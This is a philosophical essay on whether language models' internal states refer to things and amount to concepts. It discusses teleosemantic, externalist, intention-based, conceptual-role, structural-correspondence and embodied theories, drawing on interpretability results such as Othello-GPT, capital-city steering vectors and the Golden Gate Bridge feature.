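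A defender of the argument can answer that raters often approve of answers because they are true. If a rater checks the capital of Australia in an atlas, then the fact that Canberra is the capital is part of why training preserved the internal state that produced the right answer. This reply seems good for facts that raters can check easily, but weak for obscure medical claims that they judge by how convincing they sound. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to areas where the training emphasised accuracy. When software can check an answer, such as whether a program runs, developers can also avoid relying on opinion. So human feedback could give a model reference on some topics but not on others.

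The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a procedure as marginal as post-training made the difference between having meaning and lacking it, since most of a model's abilities come from the earlier phase. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning and impressive performance are separate matters, and that many simple animals have meaningful internal states. This reply is fair, but a related problem remains. If the first phase produced a state that tracks Mars and post-training left it unchanged, the state gained a function from post-training only if its link to Mars affected what post-training kept or changed. Coelho Mollo and Millière give a plausible account of how this could happen, but they do not demonstrate it for any particular vector in a language model.

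Their theory also implies that two identical models can differ in whether their states refer to anything, which many people will find hard to accept. They imagine a model whose randomly set weights happen to be identical to those of a trained model. Both models would give the same results on every test of a vector's sensitivity, specificity and causal effect, but on this theory only the trained model's states refer to anything, because only they result from training. If that is right, experiments on activations can't establish reference by themselves, and researchers also need to know how training produced the activations. Anyone who finds this difference absurd has a reason to reject historical theories of content, for people as well as for models.

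### Why cameras and robot bodies do not settle it

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that connecting a model to a camera or a robot is neither necessary nor sufficient for its representations to refer to things. The claim that it is unnecessary depends entirely on the argument about post-training.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use examples to argue that cameras and bodies are also insufficient. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match photographs with their captions. This links its representations of words to representations of images, which is a limited form of sensorimotor grounding, but its training rewarded only correct matches. They therefore doubt that its states have the function of tracking things in the world. This seems hard to reconcile with what they write about Othello-GPT, whose training also rewarded only correct predictions. A state that tracks dogs would help CLIP match dog photographs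 to dog captions, just as a state that tracks the board helps Othello-GPT predict legal moves.

The robot example is more convincing. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps, and a separate controller moves the robot. The developers did not retrain the language model on whether the robot's actions succeeded, so adding a body did not change the history or function of the model's states. By contrast, some models are themselves trained to turn images and instructions into successful movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which shares its title with their earlier paper, gives Google's Gemini Robotics as a recent example. Such training plausibly selects some of the model's states because they help it act successfully.

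None of this would show that a model understands anything. The neurons that detect edges do not understand edges, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think the same may be true of a language model's internal states. In the blog post, they add that having states with content does not entail having a mind or being conscious. The content also might not match any human concept. A vector that researchers label "Mars" could refer to something that was useful in training but that people have no word for.

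### Borrowing reference from a community

There may be an easier way to show that a model's states refer to things, without checking how training shaped each one. In the 1970s several philosophers argued that what a person's words refer to depends partly on things outside that person's head, a view called externalism. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because other English speakers could. Saul Kripke described how a name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that leads back to the person who was given the name.

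Tyler Burge extended the idea from words to thoughts. In his example, a patient tells a doctor that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient is wrong, but he still has a false belief about arthritis rather than a true belief about some other condition. How his community uses the word helps determine which concept he has. This matters for language models because it suggests that someone can have a concept while badly misunderstanding it. But Burge's patient is already a thinker with beliefs, and he is willing to let the doctor correct him.

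In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply externalism to language models. They imagine Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano comes from an article that wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, so he refers to Peano despite knowing nothing true about him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a model's training data have the same kind of history, and that this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

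Ostertag (2025) raises two objections in *Language Models and Externalism*. One is that Kripke's account requires more than a causal chain. People who learn a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

The other objection is that a word's history does not single out what it refers to. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. The history of "water" on Earth explains why the word refers to H₂O instead of XYZ, because XYZ played no part in that history. But it does not explain why the word refers to H₂O instead of oxygen, since every sample of water that people talked about also contained oxygen. Ostertag considers whether deferring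 to chemists would help, and replies that chemists also use "water" differently in different contexts. A chemist who asks for warm water to heat a flask does not need it to be as pure as one who asks for water for an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes.

The oxygen problem shows that history alone can't fully explain reference, for people or for models. Mandelkern and Linzen could still reply that "water" already refers to H₂O among English speakers, whatever made it do so, and that a model only has to inherit that reference. The disagreement would then be about Kripke's condition, and whether a model can inherit a word's reference without intending to. Mandelkern and Linzen suspect that any intention required would be slight, such as a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that models can't have it.

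### Whether meaning requires an intention to communicate

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that a language model's outputs have no literal meaning, however useful they are. It argues that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

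Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the first premise with an example of an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes that she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently. They then extend the argument to all words, on the grounds that sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves and could belong to any number of possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which language they belong to on each occasion.

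The required intention can be implicit. Sita doesn't have to think about linguistic conventions, as long as her thought about a flying mammal explains why she said "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a model's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell out an English sentence. They say readers give it an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. This also explains how people can learn from chatbots, since readers choose the interpretation most likely to be informative.

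The bat example shows that intentions can decide between a word's two existing meanings, but it is less clear that every meaningful sentence needs its own intention. A departure board at a railway station can display a sentence about a delay that nobody has ever thought or intended, and passengers would still take it to be meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could point to the intentions of the board's designers. They make a similar point about photocopies, which keep the meaning of the original because the copier preserves what the author wrote. But if designers' intentions can give meaning to sentences the designers never saw, it is not obvious why the intentions of a model's developers and users could not do the same.

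The requirement for an intention to communicate does not apply to internal representations. Sita's concept of a flying mammal does not get its content from her intending to communicate something with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves hold that her intentions consist of such concepts, so the concepts must already have their content. They therefore need a separate argument about what happens inside a model, and they offer several.

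A model starts with the same vector for "bat" whether the text is about mammals or sport, but its later vectors are context-sensitive, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out. "Bat" in a text about caves can end up with a quite different vector from "bat" in a text about cricket. The argument that the vector cannot settle which meaning is intended therefore applies only to the starting vector.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that because training rewards predicting tokens, any implicit beliefs a model had would be about tokens. This is close to the inference that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a better argument with a thought experiment about English*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If the people who wrote the training data had spoken English* but produced the same text, training would have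 resulted in the same weights and outputs. So nothing in the model could depend on what the words mean.

An externalist can accept that the two models would be internally identical and still hold that their states are about different things, just as people on Earth and Twin Earth could be in identical states but think about different liquids. The text would also probably not stay the same if the words' meanings changed. People write about things that happen around them, so if "lemon" meant thunderstorm, they would presumably stop writing about squeezing lemons over fish.

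So the argument about intentions does not show that a model's internal states lack reference. If anything, whether a model has intentions depends on whether its internal states refer. If a model had an internal state that was about flying mammals, and that state caused it to output "bat", the model would be close to meeting Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own standard for an implicit intention. They deny that models have such states, but to support that denial they need a theory of how internal states get their content.

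### Whether inherited grounding belongs to the model

According to Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, models don't solve the grounding problem but get around it, by using text that people have already grounded. They set out their view in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects and the mappings between them. For a person in situation h with a question, P_human(h) is the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(h) is the set of claims that a reader takes from the model's output. The model succeeds if

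P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that every claim in its answer is also in the human set. In one of their examples, an answer that lists light, carbon dioxide and soil fails because soil is not in the human set.

This test measures agreement with human sources, and it would give the same result whether or not a model's states referred to anything. The argument about reference comes from the accompanying diagram, which has an arrow from people to the world, representing experience, but no such arrow for the model. In the diagram, a human reader interprets the model's output. Floridi and colleagues conclude that the model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. But the diagram only shows their assumptions about who has access to the world and who does the interpreting, and someone who disagreed with those assumptions would draw it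 differently.

Floridi and colleagues reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière that even if some internal states track the world, they do so only because people first grounded the training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the connection depends on people, but answer that this explains how the states came to refer without showing that they fail to, since most people's thoughts about uranium also depend on other people to refer to it. The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because Floridi and colleagues allow that a model's outputs may be grounded, "but not by the LLM".

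A model still differs from someone who has only heard of uranium. That person has seen and lifted other metals, so they can think of uranium as a heavy metal, while a model trained only on text has learned everything second-hand. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière call this complete dependence on people a substantial difference. The difference might matter if second-hand concepts can only be built out of first-hand ones, but that is a claim about human concepts and needs evidence from people.

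Floridi and colleagues do not think cameras or robot bodies would make up for this, since the system would still process sensor data instead of having experiences. This changes the question from whether a state refers to something to whether the system experiences anything. One could also reply that a brain has only nerve signals to work with, so they would need to explain why signals from an eye provide access to the world when signals from a camera do not. They admit that it is contentious whether a sufficiently rich connection to the world could ever be enough.

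Reto Gubelmann (2024) argues that the problem does not apply to language models. Floridi and colleagues describe his position as drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. Training on human feedback brings a model into practices governed by norms about how to use words, and on this view that is enough for its words to have meaning, without connecting each vector to an object. This fits the view that concepts are abilities, but it makes the content of individual vectors, which much interpretability research studies, much less important.

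Floridi and colleagues respond that people use models within these practices, but models do not take part in them. To take part, a speaker must be able to give reasons and be responsible for what they say, which Floridi and colleagues believe requires conscious agency. They are right that adjusting a model's weights after a poor rating is not the same as persuading it with a reason. But their standard is too demanding as a condition for having any concepts. A two-year-old who points at a dog and says "dog" can't defend the claim, and nobody would hold the child responsible for getting it wrong.

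## Whether relations among representations are enough for a concept

A child who points at a dog and says "dog" usually also knows, for example, that dogs bark and that puppies grow into dogs. According to conceptual role semantics, connections of this kind give a representation its meaning. If that is right, a language model's internal states could be meaningful because of how they relate to one another, even if nothing connects them directly to dogs.

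### Meaning as a role in thought

Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, describes the meaning of a representation as its role in a thinker's perception, thought and decision-making. The role includes both what the representation actually leads to and what it would lead to in other circumstances. It excludes effects unrelated to meaning, so if happy thoughts strengthen the immune system, that is not part of what they mean. Block traces the theory to Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars, and its contemporary form to papers by Gilbert Harman and Hartry Field.

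The theory works well for "and". A person who believes that it is raining and that it is cold can conclude "it is raining and it is cold", and can infer either half from that sentence. Someone who finds these inferences compelling without needing a further reason means by "and" what other people mean, and the word doesn't name an object. The theory also works well for the terms of Newton's physics. "Force", "mass" and "momentum" can't be defined in words students already understand, so students learn the terms together by using them to solve problems.

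Putnam's Twin Earth is a problem for the theory, because duplicates on the two planets have internal states with the same roles but think about different liquids. Block and others respond by dividing meaning into two factors. One is the representation's role inside the thinker, which fixes its narrow meaning. The other is what the representation refers to, which a causal or other theory of reference has to explain.

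A thought's role in reasoning and what the thought is about can each change while the other stays the same. *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block 1986) imagines a teenager on Earth and her duplicate on Twin Earth, who both think "Michael Jackson struts". The thought plays the same role in each of them, and helps explain why they both buy concert tickets, but they are thinking about different singers. If the singer on Twin Earth cannot strut and a stuntman does it for him, the duplicate's thought is false while the Earth teenager's is true. The thoughts "Cicero orates" and "Tully orates" are about the same man but can play different roles, since someone who does not know that Cicero is Tully may believe one and not the other.

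Harman's version has only one factor. As Block describes it, conceptual roles extend into the world, from what a thinker perceives to what the thinker acts on, so they already include much of what Block assigns to reference. Block has argued that the two versions do not differ in substance, but they suggest different descriptions of a model that processes only text. On Harman's version, the model's conceptual roles start and end with text, so it has at most a shortened form of the human role. On the two-factor version, the model could have much of the narrow meaning of "lemon", while the word's reference would come from the people who wrote the training text. The model would still lack some of the narrow meaning, because Block's internal roles include signals from the sense organs.

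Fodor thought that such gaps were a problem for the whole theory. Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from an early age, could mean what anyone else means by "Water tastes great", although none of her thoughts had the usual links to sights and sounds. Block replies that her concept of water is about the same thing as other people's, and that the referential factor can account for what they share. This seems right about Keller, but it relies partly on reference, so someone who wants a theory without reference can't use it.

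### Concepts with nothing to point at

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply the theory to language models. They object that the octopus example assumes without argument that reference determines meaning. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

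"Meaning without reference in large language models" lists meaningful expressions that have no obvious referent. Nobody can point at justice or wit. People understand the phrases "aphid-sized accordion" and "perpetual motion machine", even though there are no such accordions and such a machine is impossible. San Francisco has no king, but people can even reason about where he would live, which is presumably the Presidio.

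These examples show that an expression can be meaningful without a referent of its own, but not that a whole system of concepts could be meaningful if none of them referred to anything. A critic can say that "aphid-sized accordion" makes sense because there are aphids and accordions. "Justice" is harder for the critic to explain because it has no such parts, though people learn it partly from seeing others treated fairly and unfairly. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inferentialism, which explains meaning through inference, has to connect language to the world somewhere, for example when someone sees a cat and says "this is a cat".

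Piantadosi and Hill's best example is the postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of printed paper, but a country could have glass stamps or stamps larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these possibilities. Roughly speaking, in each case someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. The meaning of "stamp" therefore changes along with the meanings of related words. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

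The example is a good argument that a stamp's appearance does not fix the concept. It is a weaker argument against reference, because externalists never required speakers to consider every possible referent in advance. Someone can use the role to pick out stamps only if they already have the concepts of payment, letters and delivery. If those concepts consist only of relations to further concepts, the regress in Harnad's dictionary example starts again.

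Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important, like colour, for some concepts and not for others. People had a meaningful concept of water before anyone knew that water is H₂O, and that discovery enriched the concept. Likewise, the octopus has part of the concept of a coconut but does not know what coconuts look like. This is a sensible description of how concepts grow, but it greatly lowers the standard for having some meaning, because a program that only connected "stamp" with "letter" would have a small part of a concept's role.

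If meaning depends on how internal states relate to one another, we cannot tell from a model's architecture or training objective whether its states have meaning. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers have to examine the states themselves. They mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It never received a zinc ion as input, yet it often correctly arranges the parts of a protein around the place where the ion belongs. The argument applies to optimists as well as sceptics, since training on most of what people have written does not show that a model has concepts.

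People's concepts shape what they write, so a learner may be able to work back from text to the relations among those concepts, much as physicists could work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. It is hard to judge in the abstract how much of that structure a learner can recover, but a simple example shows what kind of information relations can and cannot provide.

### Four colours on a circle

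Place red, yellow, green and blue in that order around a circle. Neighbours are at distance 1 and opposites at distance 2:

d(red, yellow) = d(yellow, green) = d(green, blue) = d(blue, red) = 1

d(red, green) = d(yellow, blue) = 2

Suppose a system has four internal states with exactly these distances, and someone wants to work out from the distances alone which state stands for red. Swapping red and green gives the order green, yellow, red, blue. Red is still 1 from yellow and blue and 2 from green, and every other distance is also unchanged. There are 24 ways to assign the four colours to the four states, and 8 of them give the same distances. Across those 8, red is assigned to each of the four states at least once, so the distances alone don't determine which state stands for red.

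Adding another colour removes most of the ambiguity. If we put orange halfway between red and yellow, at distance ½ from each and 1½ from green and blue, then swapping red and green would put red 1½ from orange, so that swap no longer works. Only two of the 8 arrangements still fit the distances, the original and one that swaps red with yellow and green with blue. We can rule out the second by adding black at distance 3 from yellow, the lightest of the colours, and 2½ from the rest. Swapping red with yellow would then change their distances from black, so only the original arrangement remains.

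Ordinary writing has many more asymmetries than this. People connect red with blood and ripe tomatoes, and green with grass and unripe tomatoes. To swap red and green while keeping the same pattern of relations, one would also have to swap blood with grass, and then find something in people's writing about lawns that matches bleeding, bandages and hospitals. Each swap requires others, and eventually one of them will probably have no match. So a model trained on enough text could probably give "red" a position in its network of relations that no other colour could occupy.

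Even a unique position among the network's states does not make a state about red. The four seasons also form a circle in which each has two neighbours and one opposite, so the original distances fit the seasons as well as they fit the colours. Extra relations rule out the seasons, but one can always define matching relations among some other set of objects. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's theory of perception. Asymmetries inside the network can distinguish red from green only once something else establishes that its states are about colours.

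Completing the match takes very few examples, however. In the original example with four colours, showing someone which state goes with red leaves two of the eight arrangements, and showing them which goes with yellow leaves one. Green and blue then follow without further examples. This favours a two-factor view, since relations largely distinguish the colours from one another, but something outside the network has to connect it to colours. For a text-only model, the community whose words it learned might provide that connection. Piantadosi and Hill cite findings that text-trained models recover some of the geometry of colour, which suggests that these models have at least part of the necessary structure. Even a perfect match would leave open whether the system sees anything, because the distances between colours are the same whatever red looks like.

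### Which relations belong to the concept

A theory of conceptual roles has to specify which relations matter. Holism is the view that they all do, so the meaning of "dog" depends on its connections to every other word. Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that this would make psychology impossible. If one person believes that dogs dislike thunder and another does not, they would have different concepts of a dog, so no generalisation about beliefs about dogs would apply to both. A model's concepts would also change every time its developers trained it on another article.

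Block describes two ways to avoid this. One is to count only some inferences as part of a concept, perhaps those that people find immediately compelling or those that explain the rest of its use. "A dog is an animal" would probably count, while "dogs dislike thunder" would not. Quine doubted that anyone can draw this line in a principled way. The other is to require similar concepts instead of identical ones. That seems enough for ordinary psychology and for comparing people with models, though it turns a yes-or-no question into one about how much similarity is enough. If holism showed that a model's concept of a dog could never match a person's, it would also show that no two people share one.

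Mistakes are a harder problem. People sometimes mistake a coyote for a dog, but no one concludes from this that their concept of a dog applies to coyotes. Block uses an example from Kripke in which someone says that 57 + 65 is 5. The person might be making a mistake about addition, or correctly using "+" for a different function that gives 5 in this one case. Later corrections wouldn't settle which, because they could also fit more than one function. Similarly, when a model misclassifies coyotes as dogs, the misclassification is part of the representation's conceptual role, so something other than that role has to make it an error. One answer, from the historical theories of reference, is that the representation has a function it has failed to perform.

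### Association and inference

A model trained to predict text learns connections that reflect inferences, such as the one from "salt" to "dissolves in water". It also learns associations, such as the one from "salt" to "pepper", even though the presence of salt doesn't imply that there is pepper. Piantadosi and Hill write that once a model assigns a high probability to the claim that stamps are affixed to letters so that they can be delivered, it has some important pieces of the conceptual role. But the model could do this because of association alone. A better test is whether the connection changes appropriately when the circumstances do. If letters travelled free of charge, a person would infer that nobody needed to buy stamps, even though letters would still make them think of stamps.

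Gottlieb and colleagues, who argue that models would think only by association, use a test of this kind. They distinguish associations from inferences by what can change them, and hold that only non-rational interventions can change an association. In their view, every way of changing how a model moves from one state to another is a way of changing associations. They also warn against concluding too much from success at a task. For example, human vision has to solve problems that require inference, such as working out an object's shape from ambiguous light, but the visual system does this without the person inferring anything.

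A sentence in a prompt, such as "In this country, letters travel free", can change a model's answer about stamps without retraining. This looks like a response to a reason, but someone who thinks models only associate can say that the sentence is just another cue. Both descriptions predict the new answer, so outputs alone are unlikely to settle which is right.

The evidence needed to settle this question depends partly on what inference is, and Gottlieb and colleagues discuss three accounts. Paul Boghossian requires thinkers to take their premises to support their conclusion, which is a demanding condition for a model to meet. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require a formal rule, built into the system, that applies to anything of the right form, whether a black chair or a brown couch. Cameron Buckner thinks inference is a refined kind of association. In his example, lionesses learn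 that a giraffe, normally too dangerous to hunt, is safe prey when stuck in a sandy riverbed. On his account, a model that sorts new situations this flexibly may already be inferring, even if it only uses similarities.

Some evidence suggests that models use both formal rules and associations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes research that identified a mechanism in language models for processing the logical form of a syllogism. Other mechanisms that respond to the syllogism's content can overwhelm the first, so a model is less likely to accept a valid argument that concludes that some apples are institutions than one that concludes that all apples are fruits. People also find implausible syllogisms harder to accept, so this is not a clear difference between people and models. But it does suggest that we shouldn't assume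 a model's transitions are either all inferences or all associations.

### When a matching structure counts as a representation

Even if a model's states have the right relations, the model might not use them. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines what more is needed. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with things in the world so that relations among the states match relations among the things. Place cells in a rat's brain are the standard example. Each is most active in a particular location, and cells for adjacent locations are strongly connected. According to some models of navigation, the rat's brain uses this pattern of connections to find the shortest route to a goal.

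Correspondences are too common to be enough for representation. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog's brain does not represent the asteroids. Williams therefore requires that the system use the correspondence in a way that explains its success. That means the system's processing must be causally sensitive to the internal relations, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the relevant things in the world.

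Causal sensitivity excludes relations that don't affect processing. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and the differences might match something outside the brain, but no later process in the brain responds to them. Language models appear to be sensitive to at least some relations between their activations. In research that Williams describes, Jack Merullo and colleagues gave a model the example that the capital of France is Paris, then asked it for the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the model added a vector to its activations that changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model processed other prompts, it could change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it only moved the right city up the model's ranking.

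It is harder to determine whether success depends on a match with the world. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people have not heard and still write "Warsaw". A model that outputs "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital and succeeds if its task is to predict the likeliest word. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, identifies the task by looking at what the training rewarded, so human feedback can make naming the true capital the model's task. As Piantadosi and Hill conclude, the training objective does not reveal which structures a model has learned, but on Williams's theory it helps determine what counts as using them successfully, and therefore what they represent.

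People write about turquoise and navy in ways that partly reflect how similar the colours are, so a model that used only these patterns in the text could still have states that line up with the colour circle as a by-product. Williams proposes testing for this by separately changing how well the states match the world and how well they match word statistics. Australia may appear with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. If moving a model's states towards the true capitals improved its performance more than moving them towards the most frequently mentioned cities, that would be evidence that the model uses the real relation. A model trained only to predict text might still use that relation, since it could imitate someone who is bad at geography by starting from the true capital and adjusting the answer.

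Williams discusses an experiment that comes close. Yida Chen and colleagues pushed two models' activations away from the values that matched a city's real coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing them towards those values helped only slightly. But the experiment did not compare geography with word statistics, and it scored answers by whether they were true, although the models had only learned to predict text. The results are good evidence that the models use something correlated with location, but weaker evidence that they represent location itself.

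Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more confident. They treat a matching structure as one of five conditions from different theories of representation, and argue that language models satisfy all five. They also warn that probes can mislead. A probe that predicts the position on an Othello board might only be reading the list of moves from the model's activations and computing the board from it, in which case the probe, rather than the model, would have learned the structure.

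### The Generality Constraint

A representation that the model uses might still be too limited to be a concept. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the Generality Constraint, which requires that someone who can think that a is F, and who has the concept of being G, can also think that a is G. For example, a person who can think that the lemon is sour and that the car is expensive must be able to think that the lemon is expensive. The person does not have to believe this or know whether it is true. Evans allowed exceptions for combinations that make no sense, such as a sour Tuesday.

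The constraint is demanding because it applies to every suitable combination. Someone with 20 concepts of objects and 30 of properties should be able to think up to 600 simple thoughts, using 50 abilities instead of 600. This explains how people can understand sentences they have never heard. The constraint also excludes a frog's fly detector. The detector may represent a fly in front of the frog, but the frog presumably cannot use it to think that the fly is old or that it was somewhere else yesterday.

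Conceptual role semantics has some trouble explaining how the meanings of words combine. Block reports an objection by Fodor and Lepore about someone who thinks that rattling snakes are especially dangerous. This person infers danger from "rattling snake" but not from "rattling" or "snake" alone, so the role of the phrase does not follow from the roles of its parts. Block answers that the inference need not be part of the phrase's meaning. Holists, who count every inference as part of meaning, can instead say that the role of "snake" includes the inferences it supports when combined with "rattling". That answer lets the meanings combine, but it hardly explains how a person understands a new phrase, which Block leaves to psychology.

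For a language model, generality has to hold inside the model as well as in its output. A model can produce "the lemon is expensive" just because the sentence is grammatical. To meet the constraint, it would need to combine the same state for lemons with its states for price, colour and location. Researchers could test this by replacing the lemon state with one for limes in many sentences and checking whether the answers change as they should. Merullo and colleagues' capital-city vector meets part of this requirement, since the same operation works for many countries, but it has no effect in some cases, which is evidence against full generality.

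A single failure would not show that the model lacks the concept. People lose track of long sentences and misapply definitions they can state correctly, and the constraint concerns what a thinker can think, not whether the thinker always gets it right. A pattern of failures would be stronger evidence that the model lacks the concept, especially if it could use its supposed concept of a lemon only in recipes.

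### One feature for many guises

Beckmann and Queloz argue that some of the features researchers have found in language models are "functionally analogous" to human concepts. They rely on the philosopher Ruth Millikan's idea that a central function of a concept is to keep track of the same thing through its different appearances. A person can recognise a face, a voice or handwriting as belonging to the same friend. A language model receives descriptions of the same thing in different words and languages, and it can predict text better if it treats them as descriptions of one thing.

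Their main example comes from research by Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic on Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers found a feature that activates for the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input names it, describes it as the coloured bridge in San Francisco, refers to it in another language or shows a picture of it. The strongest activations occurred only for this bridge, so the feature probably doesn't just detect bridges or landmarks. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model brought up the bridge constantly, even giving it as the answer when asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's.

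These results show that the feature does much more than detect a word. Beckmann and Queloz's argument depends on prediction as well as on grouping inputs, because training keeps a distinction only if it helps the model predict what comes next. A model will distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if different words tend to follow each. This gives the feature a role in producing output, as conceptual role semantics requires. But, as with the lemon vector, steering alone does not show that the model normally uses the feature to work out anything about the bridge.

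Tracking one thing through many guises also leaves out the differences between those guises, which matter for some concepts. A feature that responded equally to "Cicero" and "Tully" would track one man well, but the model would need further states to distinguish the two ways of thinking about him. The feature therefore fits Block's referential factor better than his narrow meaning, at least until researchers find out what else the model does with it.

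Beckmann and Queloz themselves caution that models often solve a problem with several mechanisms at once. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 estimates the approximate size of the sum, separately computes the last digit, 5, and combines these and other results to reach 95. When it completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" by making sports in general more likely, while another goes from Jordan to basketball and suppresses the alternatives. Even Othello-GPT's apparent model of the board may depend on many local rules, including some that apply only when a player has just placed a piece on a particular square.

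They do not think this prevents a model from understanding things. People need simple principles because they can hold so little in working memory, while a model can use thousands of shortcuts. That is a reasonable defence if understanding means being able to produce good answers and explanations, but it is less convincing for concepts. A rule that works for one square and does not carry over to the next is the kind of limitation that the Generality Constraint excludes. The Golden Gate Bridge feature could respond to the bridge in every language and still feed into separate shortcuts, one for questions about its colour and another for questions about its location. Researchers could check by replacing the feature with one for the Brooklyn Bridge and asking about the bridge's colour, its city and the water beneath it. If only some of the answers changed, the model would have a weak claim to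 a concept of the bridge, even though it recognises the bridge well.

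## Whether human concepts depend on the senses, the body and personal memory

A language model would never have tasted a lemon, even if it could freely combine its internal state for lemons with its states for price, colour and location. Some critics think human concepts consist partly of experiences like tasting, so they would not call the model's state a concept. Psychologists have tested parts of this theory of human concepts by studying people who lack a sense. Studies of people who cannot remember their own past bear on a related objection about memory.

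### Concepts as partial re-enactments

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou developed the best-known modern version of the theory in *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999), which argues that thinking uses the same brain systems as perception. When someone handles and tastes a lemon, sensory and motor areas of the brain respond to its colour, skin and sourness. Attention picks out some of these components, and memory stores them separately, so the yellow of the lemon joins memories of other yellow things. Thinking about a lemon later partly reactivates the same areas. Barsalou calls this reactivation a simulation. It doesn't have to be conscious, so on this theory people can think of a lemon without picturing one.

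People can combine simulations, which explains how they can think of things they have never encountered, such as a purple lemon. Simulations can also draw on the thinker's bodily and mental states, and Barsalou gives "hungry" as an example. On this theory, thinking about hunger partly re-enacts being hungry, even in someone who has just eaten. Barsalou explains abstract concepts as more complex simulations that combine physical events with inner ones.

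The philosopher Jesse Prinz defended a similar view in *Furnishing the Mind* (2002), concept empiricism, which holds that all concepts are perceptual representations or combinations of them. On this view, a stored representation of how lemons look, feel and taste acts as a proxy for lemons when they are absent, and different situations can call up different proxies. Someone planning a lemon tart and someone picking lemons from a tree might therefore use different parts of what they have stored.

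The rival view is that the brain translates perceptions into amodal symbols, which don't belong to any of the senses. Amodal symbols are arbitrary in the way that words are. The word "chair" doesn't resemble a chair, and the words "blue" and "green" are no more alike than "blue" and "red". Barsalou thinks that many neural networks are amodal too, because they start from random weights, which makes the pairing of inputs with internal patterns arbitrary. This only partly fits language models. The individual numbers in a vector are arbitrary, but the distances between vectors are not, and text-trained models recover some of the geometry of colour. Their vectors therefore share a property that Barsalou associates with perceptual symbols, although the models did not get it by seeing colours.

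### Activation that accompanies a concept

Several findings support the theory. Barsalou cites evidence that damage to the visual system interferes with thinking about categories people know mainly by sight, such as birds. In 2003, Diane Pecher, René Zeelenberg and Barsalou found that people were slower to confirm that blenders can be loud after a question about the taste of cranberries than after one about rustling leaves, as if they had to switch from one sense to another. In 2004, Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller used brain scans to show that reading verbs such as "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated areas next to or overlapping with those that control the tongue, fingers and feet. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) still cites this result as support for grounded theories of meaning.

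Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza replied in 2008 that an amodal theory can explain the same results. Reading "kick" might first activate an amodal concept, and activation might then spread to the motor system because the two are closely associated. Similarly, a dog that has learned to expect food when a bell rings will salivate at the sound, but salivating is not part of hearing the bell. A fast motor response doesn't rule this out, since activation can spread through the brain in a fraction of a second.

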